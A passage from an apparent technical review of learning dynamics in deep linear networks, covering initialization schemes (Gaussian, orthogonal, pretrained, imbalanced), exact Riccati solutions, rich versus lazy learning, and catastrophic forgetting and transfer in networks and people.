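*How are linear representations learned?* (July 2026) uses similar methods to study whether a concept corresponds to the same direction of hidden-layer activity in different contexts. It considers two concepts, shape and colour, that combine into red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Subtracting the average activity for red circles from that for red squares gives one direction for shape, and the same subtraction for the blue figures gives another. The abstraction score $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. When $\alpha$ is high, a simple classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles also works well on blue ones.

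Two modes determine the score. One separates squares from circles. The other, the interaction mode, separates red squares and blue circles from the remaining two classes. If $\nu$ is the squared strength of the interaction mode in the hidden activity divided by that of the shape mode, then

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

The same ratio can describe the inputs ($\nu_x$) and the targets ($\nu_y$). For a linear network with one hidden layer, the final ratio is $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$. With $\nu_x=0.5$ and $\nu_y=0.08$, the ratio is 0.2 and the score $\alpha$ is 0.67. With balanced layers and $D$ weight matrices, the ratio in the last hidden layer is $\nu_x^{1/D}\,\nu_y^{(D-1)/D}$. For $D=5$ the score is 0.79, and as depth increases it approaches the targets' score of 0.85. If the targets contain no interaction, the final score is 1.

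During training, the score $\alpha$ can be higher than its final value. Both modes start small and grow exponentially. If the shape mode grows faster, the ratio soon becomes tiny and $\alpha$ approaches 1, then falls as the interaction mode catches up. Smaller starting weights bring $\alpha$ closer to 1. The time $\alpha$ stays near 1 grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the starting weights' size, so a researcher running an experiment of ordinary length could mistake this stage for the final state.

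These exact solutions assume that the last weight matrix is always optimal for the current hidden activity, given a penalty on large weights, and that the data are symmetric between the values of each concept. Small convolutional networks trained without these assumptions on images of coloured shapes still showed the predicted trends. Larger starting weights lowered the maximum score, and additional layers raised the final score.

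The theory also covers very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. With a smooth S-shaped activation function, the final score stays close to the linear prediction. With ReLU units, it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even targets without interaction do not guarantee a score of 1. In both cases, the nonlinear function never raises a positive score.

This last result led the researchers to test two trained models by replacing the nonlinear function in a single block with one that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, a vision model, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, the score rose for all 18 concepts tested, each a pair of languages represented by 80 word pairs. Classifiers trained on the modified activity generalized at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, with a small average gain of about one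 percentage point. Both models had already been trained, so the evidence for the predicted course of learning comes only from the smaller networks.

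## Random, orthogonal, pretrained and large starting weights

Very deep linear networks can learn quickly if every mode starts with a large strength. Aligned starting weights can provide this, but choosing them requires knowing the singular value decomposition of the data. Saxe and colleagues therefore looked for starting weights that would make learning as fast without that knowledge.

### Why products of Gaussian matrices lose most directions

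A common initialization draws each weight of an $N\times N$ matrix independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/N$. If $N$ is large, such a matrix hardly changes the length of a vector chosen in advance, and neither does a product of several such matrices. Signals therefore neither explode nor die out, which seems to be what a deep network needs.

The product scales different directions by very different amounts. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared length of a direction by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average factor is 1, but if each factor occurs 50 times in 100 layers, the squared length shrinks to $0.75^{50}$ of its original value, or less than a millionth. The average stays at 1 because a few directions grow enormously.

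Gaussian matrices behave similarly. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Saxe and colleagues computed them numerically for products of $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrices, because they knew of no complete theory. For very wide matrices, random matrix theory gives these values:

| Matrices multiplied | Largest singular value | Median | Share above 1 |
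|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.033 | 15% |
| 100 | 16.5 | $10^{-15}$ | 3% |

A random vector has a component along every axis, so the few long axes preserve its total length while most of its components nearly vanish. Most components of the error signal also shrink on the way back and barely reach the early layers, while the strongly stretched ones limit the usable learning rate.

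Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths and angles, and so do their products. The product's singular values are therefore all exactly 1 at every depth. Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for the property that the whole network scales nearly all components of an error signal by about the same factor. Preserving the average length of error signals is necessary for this but not sufficient.

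### The comparison on MNIST

To test the idea, they repeated their MNIST experiment with networks of up to 100 layers of units, again choosing the best learning rate for each depth. With independent random weights, scaled to preserve the average length of the gradients, learning time grew with depth. They drew these weights from a uniform distribution, which gives the same spread of singular values in wide layers. With random orthogonal matrices, learning time did not grow, and its curve against depth was indistinguishable from that of pretrained networks. The orthogonal and pretrained networks also learned faster than the aligned networks of the earlier experiment, whose modes started at only 0.001.

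The gap between scaled random and orthogonal weights was modest at a depth of about six, which was typical of large applications in 2013. The gap widened in deeper networks.

The exact solution does not cover orthogonal starting weights, because a random orthogonal matrix isn't aligned with the task. With 1,000 units, the overlap $q_\alpha^\top W_D\cdots W_1v_\alpha$ typically has a magnitude of about 0.03 and can have either sign, and nearly all of the network's output is crosstalk. The evidence that learning time does not depend on depth in this case is therefore experimental, and the singular values are a plausible explanation.

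For nonlinear networks, Saxe and colleagues examined only the state before training. They multiplied random orthogonal matrices by a gain $g$ and applied tanh in every layer. Below $g=1$, activity dies out with depth. Above it, the linear amplification outweighs the flattening of tanh, and activity continues chaotically through any number of layers. In a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units, a substantial share of the singular values stayed near 1 at $g=1$. The spread was still fairly mild at $g=1.1$, but gains below 1 produced extremely small singular values, so a gain slightly above 1 is safer than one slightly below.

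### When pretraining helps

Around 2006, a popular way to initialize a deep network was to train it first to reproduce its inputs, which requires no labels, and then to train it on the actual task. Deep linear networks show how this pretraining can speed up learning.

A network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its inputs from small weights ends with a first matrix of the form

$$W_1=R\,M^{1/2}P^\top .$$

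The columns of $P$ are the principal components of the inputs, which are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{xx}$. The diagonal matrix $M$ approaches the identity during pretraining, and $R$ is some orthogonal matrix. An aligned start for the task has the same form with the task's input patterns $V$ in place of $P$. Pretraining therefore produces an aligned start with mode strengths near 1 if

$$P=V .$$

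The principal components of the inputs must match the input patterns of the task, which is the same condition that kept the modes separate for correlated inputs. It approximately holds for a data set when $V^\top\Sigma_{xx}V$ is nearly diagonal, as it is for MNIST.

The condition fails, for example, when two inputs vary mostly together and the task is to report the first. If the variance is 4 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$, the task's input pattern is proportional to $(2.5,1.5)$, which is neither principal component.

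In another test, a pretrained network with five layers of units learned the digits faster than one with small random weights, even counting the time spent on pretraining. But the random network was a weak baseline, because its weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, so each layer of 200 units reduced a typical signal to about 14% of its size.

Saxe and colleagues state that pretraining can help if and only if the statistics of the inputs are consistent with the task. Orthogonal starting weights cast doubt on the "only if", because they don't depend on the data yet did just as well as pretraining on MNIST. Much of the gain in deep networks therefore probably comes from avoiding shrunken directions. Matching the task has a separate benefit, which is that it removes competition between modes.

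### A solution for prior knowledge

The learning dynamics of a linear network with one hidden layer have an exact solution even if the starting weights are large and unaligned. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) develops this solution from Fukumizu's 1998 formula.

The idea is easiest to see for a single balanced mode, which follows

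$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2su-2u^2 .$$

An equation with a linear and a quadratic term of this kind is a Riccati equation. The inverse $z=1/u$ obeys the linear equation $\tau\,dz/dt=2-2sz$, so

$$\frac1{u(t)}=\frac{e^{-2st/\tau}}{u_0}+\frac{1-e^{-2st/\tau}}{s}.$$

This is the familiar sigmoid in another form. The first term contains the starting strength and fades, while the second brings in the target.

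For a whole network, stack the weights into one matrix $G$, with $W_1^\top$ on top of $W_2$. The product $GG^\top$ has four blocks, which contain the network's map $W_2W_1$, its transpose, and the matrices $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$ that describe the hidden representation. If the inputs are whitened and the weights balanced, so that $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$, gradient flow becomes

$$\tau\frac{d}{dt}GG^\top=F\,GG^\top+GG^\top F-(GG^\top)^2,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}0&\Sigma_{yx}^\top\\ \Sigma_{yx}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

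This is a Riccati equation for matrices, and it has an explicit solution. The solution is simplest if there are as many inputs as outputs and $W_1=AV^\top$, $W_2=QA^\top$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The matrix $K=A^\top A$ then has the mode strengths on its diagonal and the crosstalk elsewhere, and

$$K(t)^{-1}=e^{-St/\tau}K(0)^{-1}e^{-St/\tau}+\left(I-e^{-2St/\tau}\right)S^{-1}.$$

With this formula we can calculate exactly how much competition between modes slows learning. For two modes with strengths 2 and 1, both starting at 0.001 with $\tau=1000$, the half-learning times without crosstalk are 1,900 and 3,450 steps. An initial crosstalk of 0.0005 leaves the first at 1,900 and raises the second to 3,600. The crosstalk peaks at 0.08 around step 2,150, then vanishes. Braun and colleagues found similar temporary peaks, which appear when a link from one mode's input pattern to another's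 output pattern grows large enough for gradient descent to correct it.

The general solution allows other orientations of the starting weights and unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, but it still assumes whitened inputs and balanced weights. The starting map and the target must also have full rank, which excludes a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output. The starting map must not point exactly against the target in any direction. A balanced mode with negative strength approaches zero and stays there, although in simulations rounding errors eventually push it off the saddle point.

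### Silent alignment

The same formula shows how small starting weights become aligned with the task, as the theory assumes. If the example starts with strengths of $10^{-6}$ and crosstalk half that size, then by step 2,000 the error has fallen by only 0.2%, but the crosstalk has dropped from 50% to 7% of the first mode's strength. Theorists call this early alignment "silent alignment".

It occurs because the growth rates differ while all the weights are small. Mode $\alpha$ grows as $e^{2s_\alpha t/\tau}$, but crosstalk between modes 1 and 2 grows only as $e^{(s_1+s_2)t/\tau}$, so it shrinks relative to the stronger mode as $e^{-(s_1-s_2)t/\tau}$. This rate does not depend on the size of the starting weights, but smaller starting weights delay the fall in the error. If two modes are equally strong, neither outgrows the crosstalk. Braun and colleagues showed that the crosstalk then peaks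 at about the time the modes are half learned.

Martin and colleagues worked out in October 2026 how alignment proceeds in wide networks. In a network of fixed size, the squared misalignment of the patterns of the $k$ strongest modes falls at least as fast as $e^{-2(s_k-s_{k+1})t/\tau}$, where $s_k-s_{k+1}$ is the gap in strength between modes $k$ and $k+1$. As the network and the task grow together, these gaps shrink, and the misalignment of a fixed share of the modes is only guaranteed to fall as $1/t$. This is much slower, but alignment still comes before the error falls if the starting weights are small enough.

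Width also removes the separate steps in the error curve. The network learns stronger modes first, so at any moment it has learned the modes above some threshold strength, which falls during training. With $\tau=1000$ and starting weights of squared size $10^{-6}$, the threshold is 1.38 at step 5,000 and 0.69 at step 10,000. In a small network the error drops separately as the threshold passes each mode, but in a very wide one the drops merge into a smooth decline. Lampinen and Ganguli had described this falling threshold for aligned starting weights, and Martin and colleagues derived it from random ones. In the limit of small starting weights, the remaining error comes entirely from modes below the threshold, not from misalignment.

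### The first gradient step

Alignment starts with the first step of training. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated its effect on every hidden layer of a very wide network with one output, random weights and any number of layers. They describe each layer by a kernel, a table of how similar its activity is for each pair of $n$ training examples. Before training, every layer has the kernel $K_x$ of the inputs. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, hidden layer $\ell$ has

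$$K_x+\frac{\eta^2d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\,y\,y^\top K_x,\qquad d_\ell=1^2+2^2+\dots+\ell^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the list of target outputs. The added term makes examples more similar if the inputs associate them with similar targets. It is 5 times as strong in the second hidden layer as in the first, and 14 times as strong in the third.

Bhandarkar and Hanin used the new features for ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, to see whether they help. The penalty shrinks predictions, and the added term in the kernel multiplies them all by the same constant, which is at least 1. This restores some of the signal the penalty removed, but it also amplifies noise. If all input directions have the same variance, using the new features never beats ridge regression with the best penalty on the original inputs.

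An advantage appears if the inputs vary more along one direction and the target depends on that direction. Suppose the variance is 11 along that direction and 1 elsewhere, and there are a fifth as many examples as input dimensions. The proof then guarantees a gain if the signal-to-noise ratio along the direction is between 0.13 and 0.48. Turning towards the task therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions. For whitened inputs, for which most exact solutions hold, a single step gives no advantage by this measure.

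### Large weights: rich and lazy learning

Small starting weights lead to rich learning, in which the hidden representation comes to reflect the task. Large random weights usually lead to lazy learning, in which a small relative change in the weights is enough to fit the data. The hidden representation therefore hardly changes, and the network learns like a model that is linear in its weights. Its error falls exponentially, without a plateau.

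Whether a network learns a task-specific representation depends on the balance of its starting weights as well as their size. Braun and colleagues proved that, under the conditions of their solution, balanced weights of any size end with $W_1^\top W_1=VSV^\top$, the same representation that small weights produce. In simulations with a hierarchy of eight living things, networks with large balanced weights learned quickly and exponentially, and their hidden layers ended up representing the hierarchy. Networks with large, unbalanced random weights learned just as quickly, but their hidden layers did not represent the hierarchy. A fast exponential learning curve therefore doesn't prove that learning is lazy.

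Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the solution to layers of unequal size. They assume

$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\kappa I$$

at the start, and gradient flow preserves this relation. (They write $\lambda$ for the imbalance $\kappa$.) The solution again requires whitened inputs, as well as a hidden layer exactly as wide as the narrower of input and output, but it drops the conditions on rank and orientation. For an aligned mode, $\kappa=b^2-a^2$, and the earlier equation for unequal weights becomes

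$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{\kappa^2+4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

If $\kappa=0$, the root is $2u$ and the curve is a sigmoid. If $|\kappa|$ is much larger than $2s$, the root is nearly constant and the gap shrinks as $e^{-|\kappa|t/\tau}$, at the same rate for every mode. The following half-learning times, in steps, show the change for $\tau=1000$ and $u_0=0.001$:

| Imbalance $\lvert\kappa\rvert$ | $s=2$ | $s=0.5$ | Ratio |
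|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 6,200 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 2,880 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 475 | 660 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 69 | 69 | 1.0 |

(An appendix to the 2013 paper also solves this case, but a factor of 2 is missing from its formula for $ab$, so it doesn't reproduce these times.)

Even with a small imbalance of $\kappa=0.1$, where one weight starts at 0.32 and the other at 0.003, the weak mode takes less than half as long to learn as from a balanced start. Imbalance also lowers the largest stable learning rate, from 0.5 at $\kappa=0$ to 0.19 at $\kappa=10$ for these two modes, but this offsets only a small part of the speedup.

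### What the imbalance does to the hidden layer

When the imbalance between the two weight matrices is large, the larger one changes little relative to its size, and only the smaller one adapts to form a representation that reflects the task. Which matrix is larger therefore affects generalization.

In the earlier example of the warm-blooded canary, a fully trained balanced network predicts 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the plants. If the second matrix starts much larger, the small first matrix holds the structure of the task, and the predictions rise to 0.67 and 0.33. If the first matrix starts much larger, both predictions are near zero. Dominé and colleagues observed the same pattern in their simulations.

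Imbalance also affects how much error random disturbances to the weights cause. If there are as many outputs as inputs, the leading part of this error is proportional to $\sqrt{4s^2+\kappa^2}$ for each mode. For $s=1$, an imbalance of $\kappa=10$ makes it about five times as large as in a balanced network.

Depending on the network's shape, learning can also switch from lazy to rich partway through training. If there are more outputs than hidden units and the second matrix starts with much larger weights than the first, training at first changes mainly the first matrix. But the second matrix can produce only some of the possible outputs, so if the targets lie outside that set, it eventually has to rotate too. The larger the imbalance between the matrices, the later this happens. Corlouer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that a transition from lazy to rich learning explains grokking, in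 which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

Dominé and colleagues argue that common random initializations approach their condition as layers become wider. With 160 inputs, 80 hidden units and 120 outputs, one standard initialization gives an average $\kappa$ of 0.5. But they prove convergence only for each entry of the matrix separately. For square Gaussian matrices with variance $1/N$, the eigenvalues of $W_2^\top W_2$ range from 0 to 4 however wide the layers are, so different directions in the hidden layer have different imbalances. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* also notes that random Gaussian weights do not satisfy exact balance. The formula for a single $\kappa$ therefore describes such networks only roughly.

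### Which learning times survive

The rule that learning time is inversely proportional to correlation strength holds for some of these starts and fails for others.

| Start | Learning time of a mode | Effect of the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, small random weights | inversely proportional to $s$, up to a logarithm | logarithmic |
| One hidden layer, large balanced weights | inversely proportional to $s$ | vanishes for very large weights |
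| One hidden layer, strong imbalance | about $\tau\ln2/\lvert\kappa\rvert$ for every mode | inversely proportional to $\lvert\kappa\rvert$ |
| Many layers, scaled random weights | no formula for single modes | overall time grows with depth on MNIST |
| Many layers, orthogonal weights | no formula for single modes | overall time does not grow with depth on MNIST |
| Many layers, pretrained weights | aligned solution, if the principal components match | overall time does not grow with depth on MNIST |

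Large balanced weights follow the rule more closely than small ones. If an aligned mode starts far above its target, its distance from the target falls to half the target value after $\tau\ln3/(2s)$, which is 275 steps for $s=2$ and 1,100 for $s=0.5$. The ratio of these times is exactly 4, because they lack the logarithm that reduced the ratio to 3.3 for small weights. The plateau disappears, but strong modes still settle first. The learning rate must be small enough for the large weights.

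The response time of a learned mode changes less. When the mode is near its target, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{4s^2+\kappa^2}/\tau$, so in a balanced network ($\kappa=0$) the response time is $\tau/(2s)$ whatever the size of the starting weights. For $s=2$, $\tau=1000$ and an imbalance of $\kappa=10$, the response time is 93 steps, compared with 250 in a balanced network that starts from 0.001. The half-learning time is 69 steps, compared with 1,900. A strongly unbalanced network therefore learns a new mode about as fast as it adjusts an old one.

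## Two tasks in sequence: how much is overwritten, and how fast

A network that has learned task A and then trains on task B starts with large weights that need not line up with B's modes. The 2013 solution doesn't cover this start, but if both tasks have whitened inputs, we can find the end point without it. The error on B is then half the squared distance between the network's map and B's input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma_B$, plus a constant for whatever no linear map can fit. Only one map minimizes this error, $\Sigma_B$ itself. If the hidden layers can hold all the modes and training doesn't stall, the network ends there whatever it knew before, and its error on A has risen by

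$$\tfrac12\,\|\Sigma_B-\Sigma_A\|^2 ,$$

which is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Braun and colleagues derived this result from their Riccati solution. Neither the depth of the network nor the size of its starting weights appears in it.

Suppose the network has learned the canary and the salmon from the earlier example, and task B swaps their abilities, so that the canary swims and the salmon flies. Four entries of the matrix change by 1, so the error on A rises from 0 to 2, which is also the error of an untrained network. The mode for "either animal" is the same in both tasks, so it does not change. All the forgetting comes from the mode for "canary rather than salmon", whose strength has to go from 1 to $-1$.

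The formula also covers longer sequences. If a third task C resembles A more than B does, training on C improves performance on A again. Braun and colleagues calculated the forgetting for a sequence of five tasks before training began, and the forgetting in linear networks matched the calculation. Networks with tanh or ReLU units typically forgot more, and the calculation did not predict how much.

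### Which updates reach old knowledge

The replacement is complete because whitened inputs vary equally in every direction, so B sets a target for every mode, even if that target is zero. The earlier equation for a mode with one hidden layer, $\tau\,du/dt=2u\,(s-\lambda u)$, shows how a target of zero differs from no target. If B's inputs contain the mode's input pattern but B's outputs don't depend on it, then $s=0$ and $\lambda=1$, and the mode decays. If B's inputs never contain the pattern, then $s$ and $\lambda$ are both zero and the mode doesn't change.

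That holds for aligned modes, which do not share directions in the hidden layer. In general, let one training example of B have input $x$, hidden activity $h$ and output error $e=y-\hat y$. A small gradient step on it changes the output for an old input $x'$, with hidden activity $h'$, by

$$\eta\left[(h\cdot h')\,e+(x\cdot x')\,W_2W_2^\top e\right].$$

The first term comes from the change in $W_2$ and the second from the change in $W_1$. Both are zero, so there is no interference, if the network already gives the right answer on B or if the two examples overlap neither in their inputs nor in their hidden activity.

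*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) derives a similar expression for very wide nonlinear networks. The rate of forgetting is a sum of terms, each the product of an error on A, an overlap and an error on B. The errors on A are zero right after training on A, so forgetting starts slowly even when the weights change fast.

Task B can conflict with the network's current output even when a single map solves both tasks. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies this case in shallow linear models. Each task leaves some input directions unused, so many weight settings solve it, and gradient descent moves to the one nearest the current weights. If each task has one example and the angle between their inputs is $\theta$, training on B changes the output on A's input by an amount proportional to $\sin\theta\cos\theta$.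 The change is largest at 45 degrees, the angle in the background example where the output was halved, and zero when the inputs are parallel or perpendicular.

If the model goes through both tasks $n$ times, the factor becomes $\sin\theta\cos^{2n-1}\theta$. After ten passes, forgetting is greatest at an angle of about 13 degrees. Nearly parallel inputs cause little forgetting at first, but each further pass reduces it only slightly.

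### Forgetting a mode and learning it again

The end point leaves open how long forgetting takes. Take one aligned, balanced mode that has reached strength 2, and let task B lower its target to 0 while its input pattern keeps appearing with variance 1. With one hidden layer, the equation becomes $\tau\,du/dt=-2u^2$. If $u_A$ is the strength at the switch, the solution is

$$u(t)=\frac{u_A}{1+2u_At/\tau},$$

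while in a shallow network $u(t)=u_Ae^{-t/\tau}$. For any depth above 1,

$$u(t)^{-(2-2/D)}=u_A^{-(2-2/D)}+2(D-1)\,\frac{t}{\tau}.$$

The following values are calculated here from these equations and the earlier learning-time formulas, with $\tau=1000$ steps. They are not experimental results.

| | Shallow | $D=2$ | $D=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| strength after 1,000 steps on B | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
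| strength after 5,000 steps on B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| steps to lose half | 690 | 250 | 110 |
| steps to lose 99% | 4,600 | 24,750 | 58,900 |
| steps to learn half the first time, from 0.001 | 690 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| steps to relearn half after 5,000 steps on B | 690 | 750 | 640 |

The deeper networks forget faster at first and more slowly later. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so a strong mode changes quickly when those weights are large. As the mode shrinks, so do the gradients, which slows its decay near zero just as small gradients slowed its initial growth during the first task.

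The fast start depends on using the same learning rate at every depth. If each network instead uses a twentieth of its own largest stable rate, the slow tail remains, but losing half takes 7 steps in the shallow network, 10 with $D=2$ and 12 with $D=4$.

The slow tail produces relearning savings. After 5,000 steps on B, the network with one hidden layer has an error of 1.81 on A, close to the error of 2 for a mode it never learned, so a performance test would show almost no memory of A. But the mode's remaining strength of 0.095 is 95 times its original starting strength, so when training on A resumes, the mode reaches half its final strength in about 750 steps instead of 1,900.

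For a mode of strength $s$ and $T$ steps on B, where $T$ is long enough for the mode to fall below half, the relearning time is

$$\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{2sT}{\tau}.$$

The time needed to relearn A grows only logarithmically with the time spent training on B. Training on B ten times longer, for 50,000 steps, raises it to about 1,300 steps, and the savings disappear only after about 500,000 steps on B. A shallow network saves almost nothing because its learning time hardly depends on its starting weights.

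These savings depend on balanced weights. With an imbalance $\kappa$ between the two matrices, the mode decays at the rate $\sqrt{\kappa^2+4u^2}/\tau$, so its slow tail becomes exponential when $2u$ falls below $|\kappa|$. For $\kappa=0.1$, this happens after about 8,600 steps. For $\kappa=10$, the mode is practically gone within 1,000 steps, but the network also needs only about 70 steps to relearn it.

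Savings can also be negative. If B reverses the target to $-2$ instead of lowering it to 0, the mode of a balanced network shrinks exponentially, to about $2\times10^{-9}$ after 5,000 steps. Relearning A then takes about 5,200 steps, nearly three times as many as the first time.

Such a mode also never learns B in the exact solution, because it stays at the saddle point at zero. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, it did escape, but after a long delay. A shallow network passes through zero without slowing down. The exchange of abilities between the canary and the salmon is a reversal of this kind. A perfectly balanced, aligned network would stop halfway, with an error of 0.5 on both tasks.

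### Why consistent knowledge is quick to learn

Old weights can also help. If a network with one hidden layer learns a new item through a new input unit, the item's output $\hat y$ at first follows

$$\tau\frac{d\hat y}{dt}=W_2W_2^\top\,(y-\hat y).$$

In a balanced network that has finished learning, $W_2W_2^\top=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha q_\alpha q_\alpha^\top$. The network therefore learns the part of the target along each known output pattern $q_\alpha$ at the rate $s_\alpha/\tau$, without a plateau.

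When the network trained on four living things is then trained on a robin that grows, moves and flies, it half-learns the robin's share of the first three modes in about 260, 400 and 690 steps, with $\tau=1000$. Learning the modes themselves from small weights took 1,490, 2,150 and 3,450 steps. Only the weights from the robin's input unit have to change, so learning the robin need not alter the network's outputs for the other items.

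Now suppose the robin also has a red breast, a new feature that none of the network's learned output patterns contains. Training on the robin alone attaches the feature to the hidden activity that the robin shares with other items. When the robin's output for "red breast" reaches 1, so does the canary's. Changing only $W_2$ also spreads the feature to the salmon and, more weakly, to the plants, exactly as with the warm-blooded canary. Such a change counts as generalization if the other items really have the feature, and as interference if they don't.

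McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, used deep linear networks in this way to explain a finding in rats. The rats took several weeks to learn where six differently flavoured foods were in an arena, but then learned two new flavours and their places in a single session. Surgeons removed the hippocampus, a brain region needed for fast learning, within two days of that session, and the rats still remembered the new places. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned slowly.

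In the simulation, a network first learned two birds, two fish and four plants, and then trained only on a new bird, a sparrowhawk. The sparrowhawk was small like the known sparrow, fierce like the known hawk, and had one feature of its own. Its squared error fell from 9 to 2.5 almost at once, as the network gave it the average properties of birds. Removing the remaining error severely damaged the network's knowledge of the other birds and did milder damage to its knowledge of the fish. The plants were unaffected because they share no features with animals in these data, which makes their hidden activity orthogonal to that of the animals.

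With $W_2$ frozen, the error still fell to 2.5 and performance on the other items did not get worse. To get everything right, the network had to learn a new mode that separates the three birds, which required practising the sparrowhawk together with old items. This took as long as learning all nine items from scratch. Prior knowledge speeds up learning only for the part of a new item that is consistent with it. McClelland and colleagues point out that the rats' new places lay next to familiar ones, so the experiment may have tested only the consistent part.

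They also describe an earlier simulation with a nonlinear network that showed a similar contrast. The network learned a typical new fish or bird quickly, with hardly any interference. A penguin, which the network had to classify as a bird although it swims and doesn't fly, took longer to learn and interfered much more with what the network had already learned about birds and fish.

Braun and colleagues trained a network on a hierarchy of eight living things and then on a different hierarchy, based on colour, for the same eight. The second tree had the same shape as the first, yet the network learned it no faster than a network that started from random balanced weights of similar size. This does not contradict the sparrowhawk result, because learning the sparrowhawk reuses particular output patterns stored in $W_2$, while the colour task reuses only the abstract form of a tree, which no weight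 matrix stores.

### People and networks on similar rules

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested whether this trade-off between help and harm appears in people. In task A, participants learned where six fictional plants grow on a ring-shaped dial in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter position was its summer position rotated by the same fixed angle. Task B used six new plants, and its angle was the same as in task A for one group, 30 degrees different for the second and 180 degrees different for the third. Participants then returned to task A, without feedback on the winter positions. The analysis included 305 people, each paired with a linear network with one hidden layer that trained on the same sequence of trials.

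Each plant had its own input unit, so the inputs of the two tasks never overlapped. Even so, after training on B, the networks in the 30-degree group applied B's rule to A's plants. The networks in the 180-degree group returned to A's rule without any interference, but they had learned B more slowly, after a plateau.

The geometry of the outputs explains both results. The network outputs four numbers, two coordinates for each season, and a rule confines them to a plane in that four-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between the planes of two rules that differ by $\Delta$ is $\cos(\Delta/2)$. For 30 degrees this is 0.97, so the network can reuse the old output patterns for the new plants almost unchanged, and correcting the small remaining error also rotates those patterns for the old plants. For 180 degrees the cosine is zero, so the two tasks share no modes and the network has to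 learn B's modes from small weights. Consistent with this, the measured hidden-layer activity for the two tasks lay in the same plane in the 30-degree group and in perpendicular planes in the 180-degree group.

People showed the same pattern as the networks, but the effects were smaller. They started B better if its rule was the same as A's or similar, and those in the 30-degree group were more likely than those in the 180-degree group to use B's rule when they returned to A. The difference in probability was about 0.2, whereas the networks went from never using B's rule in the 180-degree group to always using it in the 30-degree group. More interference here doesn't mean larger errors, because the measure only records which rule a person applies. Using B's rule on A's plants produces an error of 30 degrees in the similar group, but would produce one of 180 degrees in the other.

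Of the 80 people in the 30-degree group who had learned B's rule, 38 applied it to A's plants and 42 went back to A's rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 "lumpers" and the 42 "splitters".

| | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| loss of accuracy on first meeting B's plants | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| accuracy on a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| accuracy on summer positions, which follow no rule | 0.60 | 0.67 |
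| correct about which half of the study a plant came from | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Rich networks, which start with small weights, behaved like lumpers, while lazy networks, which start with large ones, behaved like splitters. The lazy networks used B's rule on A with a probability of only 0.20, but their accuracy fell by 0.43 on first exposure to B's plants, compared with 0.17 for the rich networks. Large random weights make the hidden activity for different plants nearly orthogonal, so $h\cdot h'$ is small. This small overlap both protects old knowledge and prevents transfer.

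The comparison covers only behaviour, since Holton and colleagues recorded no brain activity. They know of no biological counterpart to the size of starting weights, and they did not test whether a person who lumps in this task also does so in others. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning in brains* (2025), which did include brain data, reports interference in both its network and the human brain when the dimensions of two tasks were similar but not identical.

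### Why findings on similarity disagree

For whitened inputs, forgetting increases steadily with the difference between the tasks. Other studies, each measuring something different, found other patterns. Holton and colleagues found more interference between similar tasks than between very different ones, while others found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

*Maslow’s Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explains the peak at intermediate similarity with a nonlinear student network that learns from two teacher networks in turn. The student has two hidden units and each teacher has one. Task similarity is the overlap between the teachers' input weights. The student has separate output weights for each task, so training on B can damage A only through the shared hidden units.

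During task A, one hidden unit comes to match the first teacher and the other stays nearly idle. If the second teacher is identical to the first, reusing the first unit does no harm. If the two teachers are orthogonal, the student recruits the idle unit and largely leaves the first alone. If they are partly similar, the first unit is partly useful for task B, so gradient descent uses the idle unit for the remainder and turns the first unit towards the second teacher, which causes the forgetting.

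This account requires one unit to specialise while the other stays idle. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, showed that whether this happens depends on the starting weights. In a linear network with two hidden units, each unit forms a path from input to output, and the two paths compete to fit the data. A path learns faster when its input and output weights are imbalanced, so one that starts with much larger output weights than input weights can finish learning before the other has begun. If the paths start alike, both learn the task.

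In the nonlinear student, unequal output weights also favoured specialisation, with both sigmoidal and ReLU units. When the student didn't specialise on task A, it reused both units for B no matter how different B was from A, and forgetting decreased steadily as similarity increased. Large, unequal initial output weights for B had the same effect even after specialisation, because they pushed the student to reuse the unit that A needed. Jarvis and colleagues found qualitatively similar results on a task built from handwritten digits.

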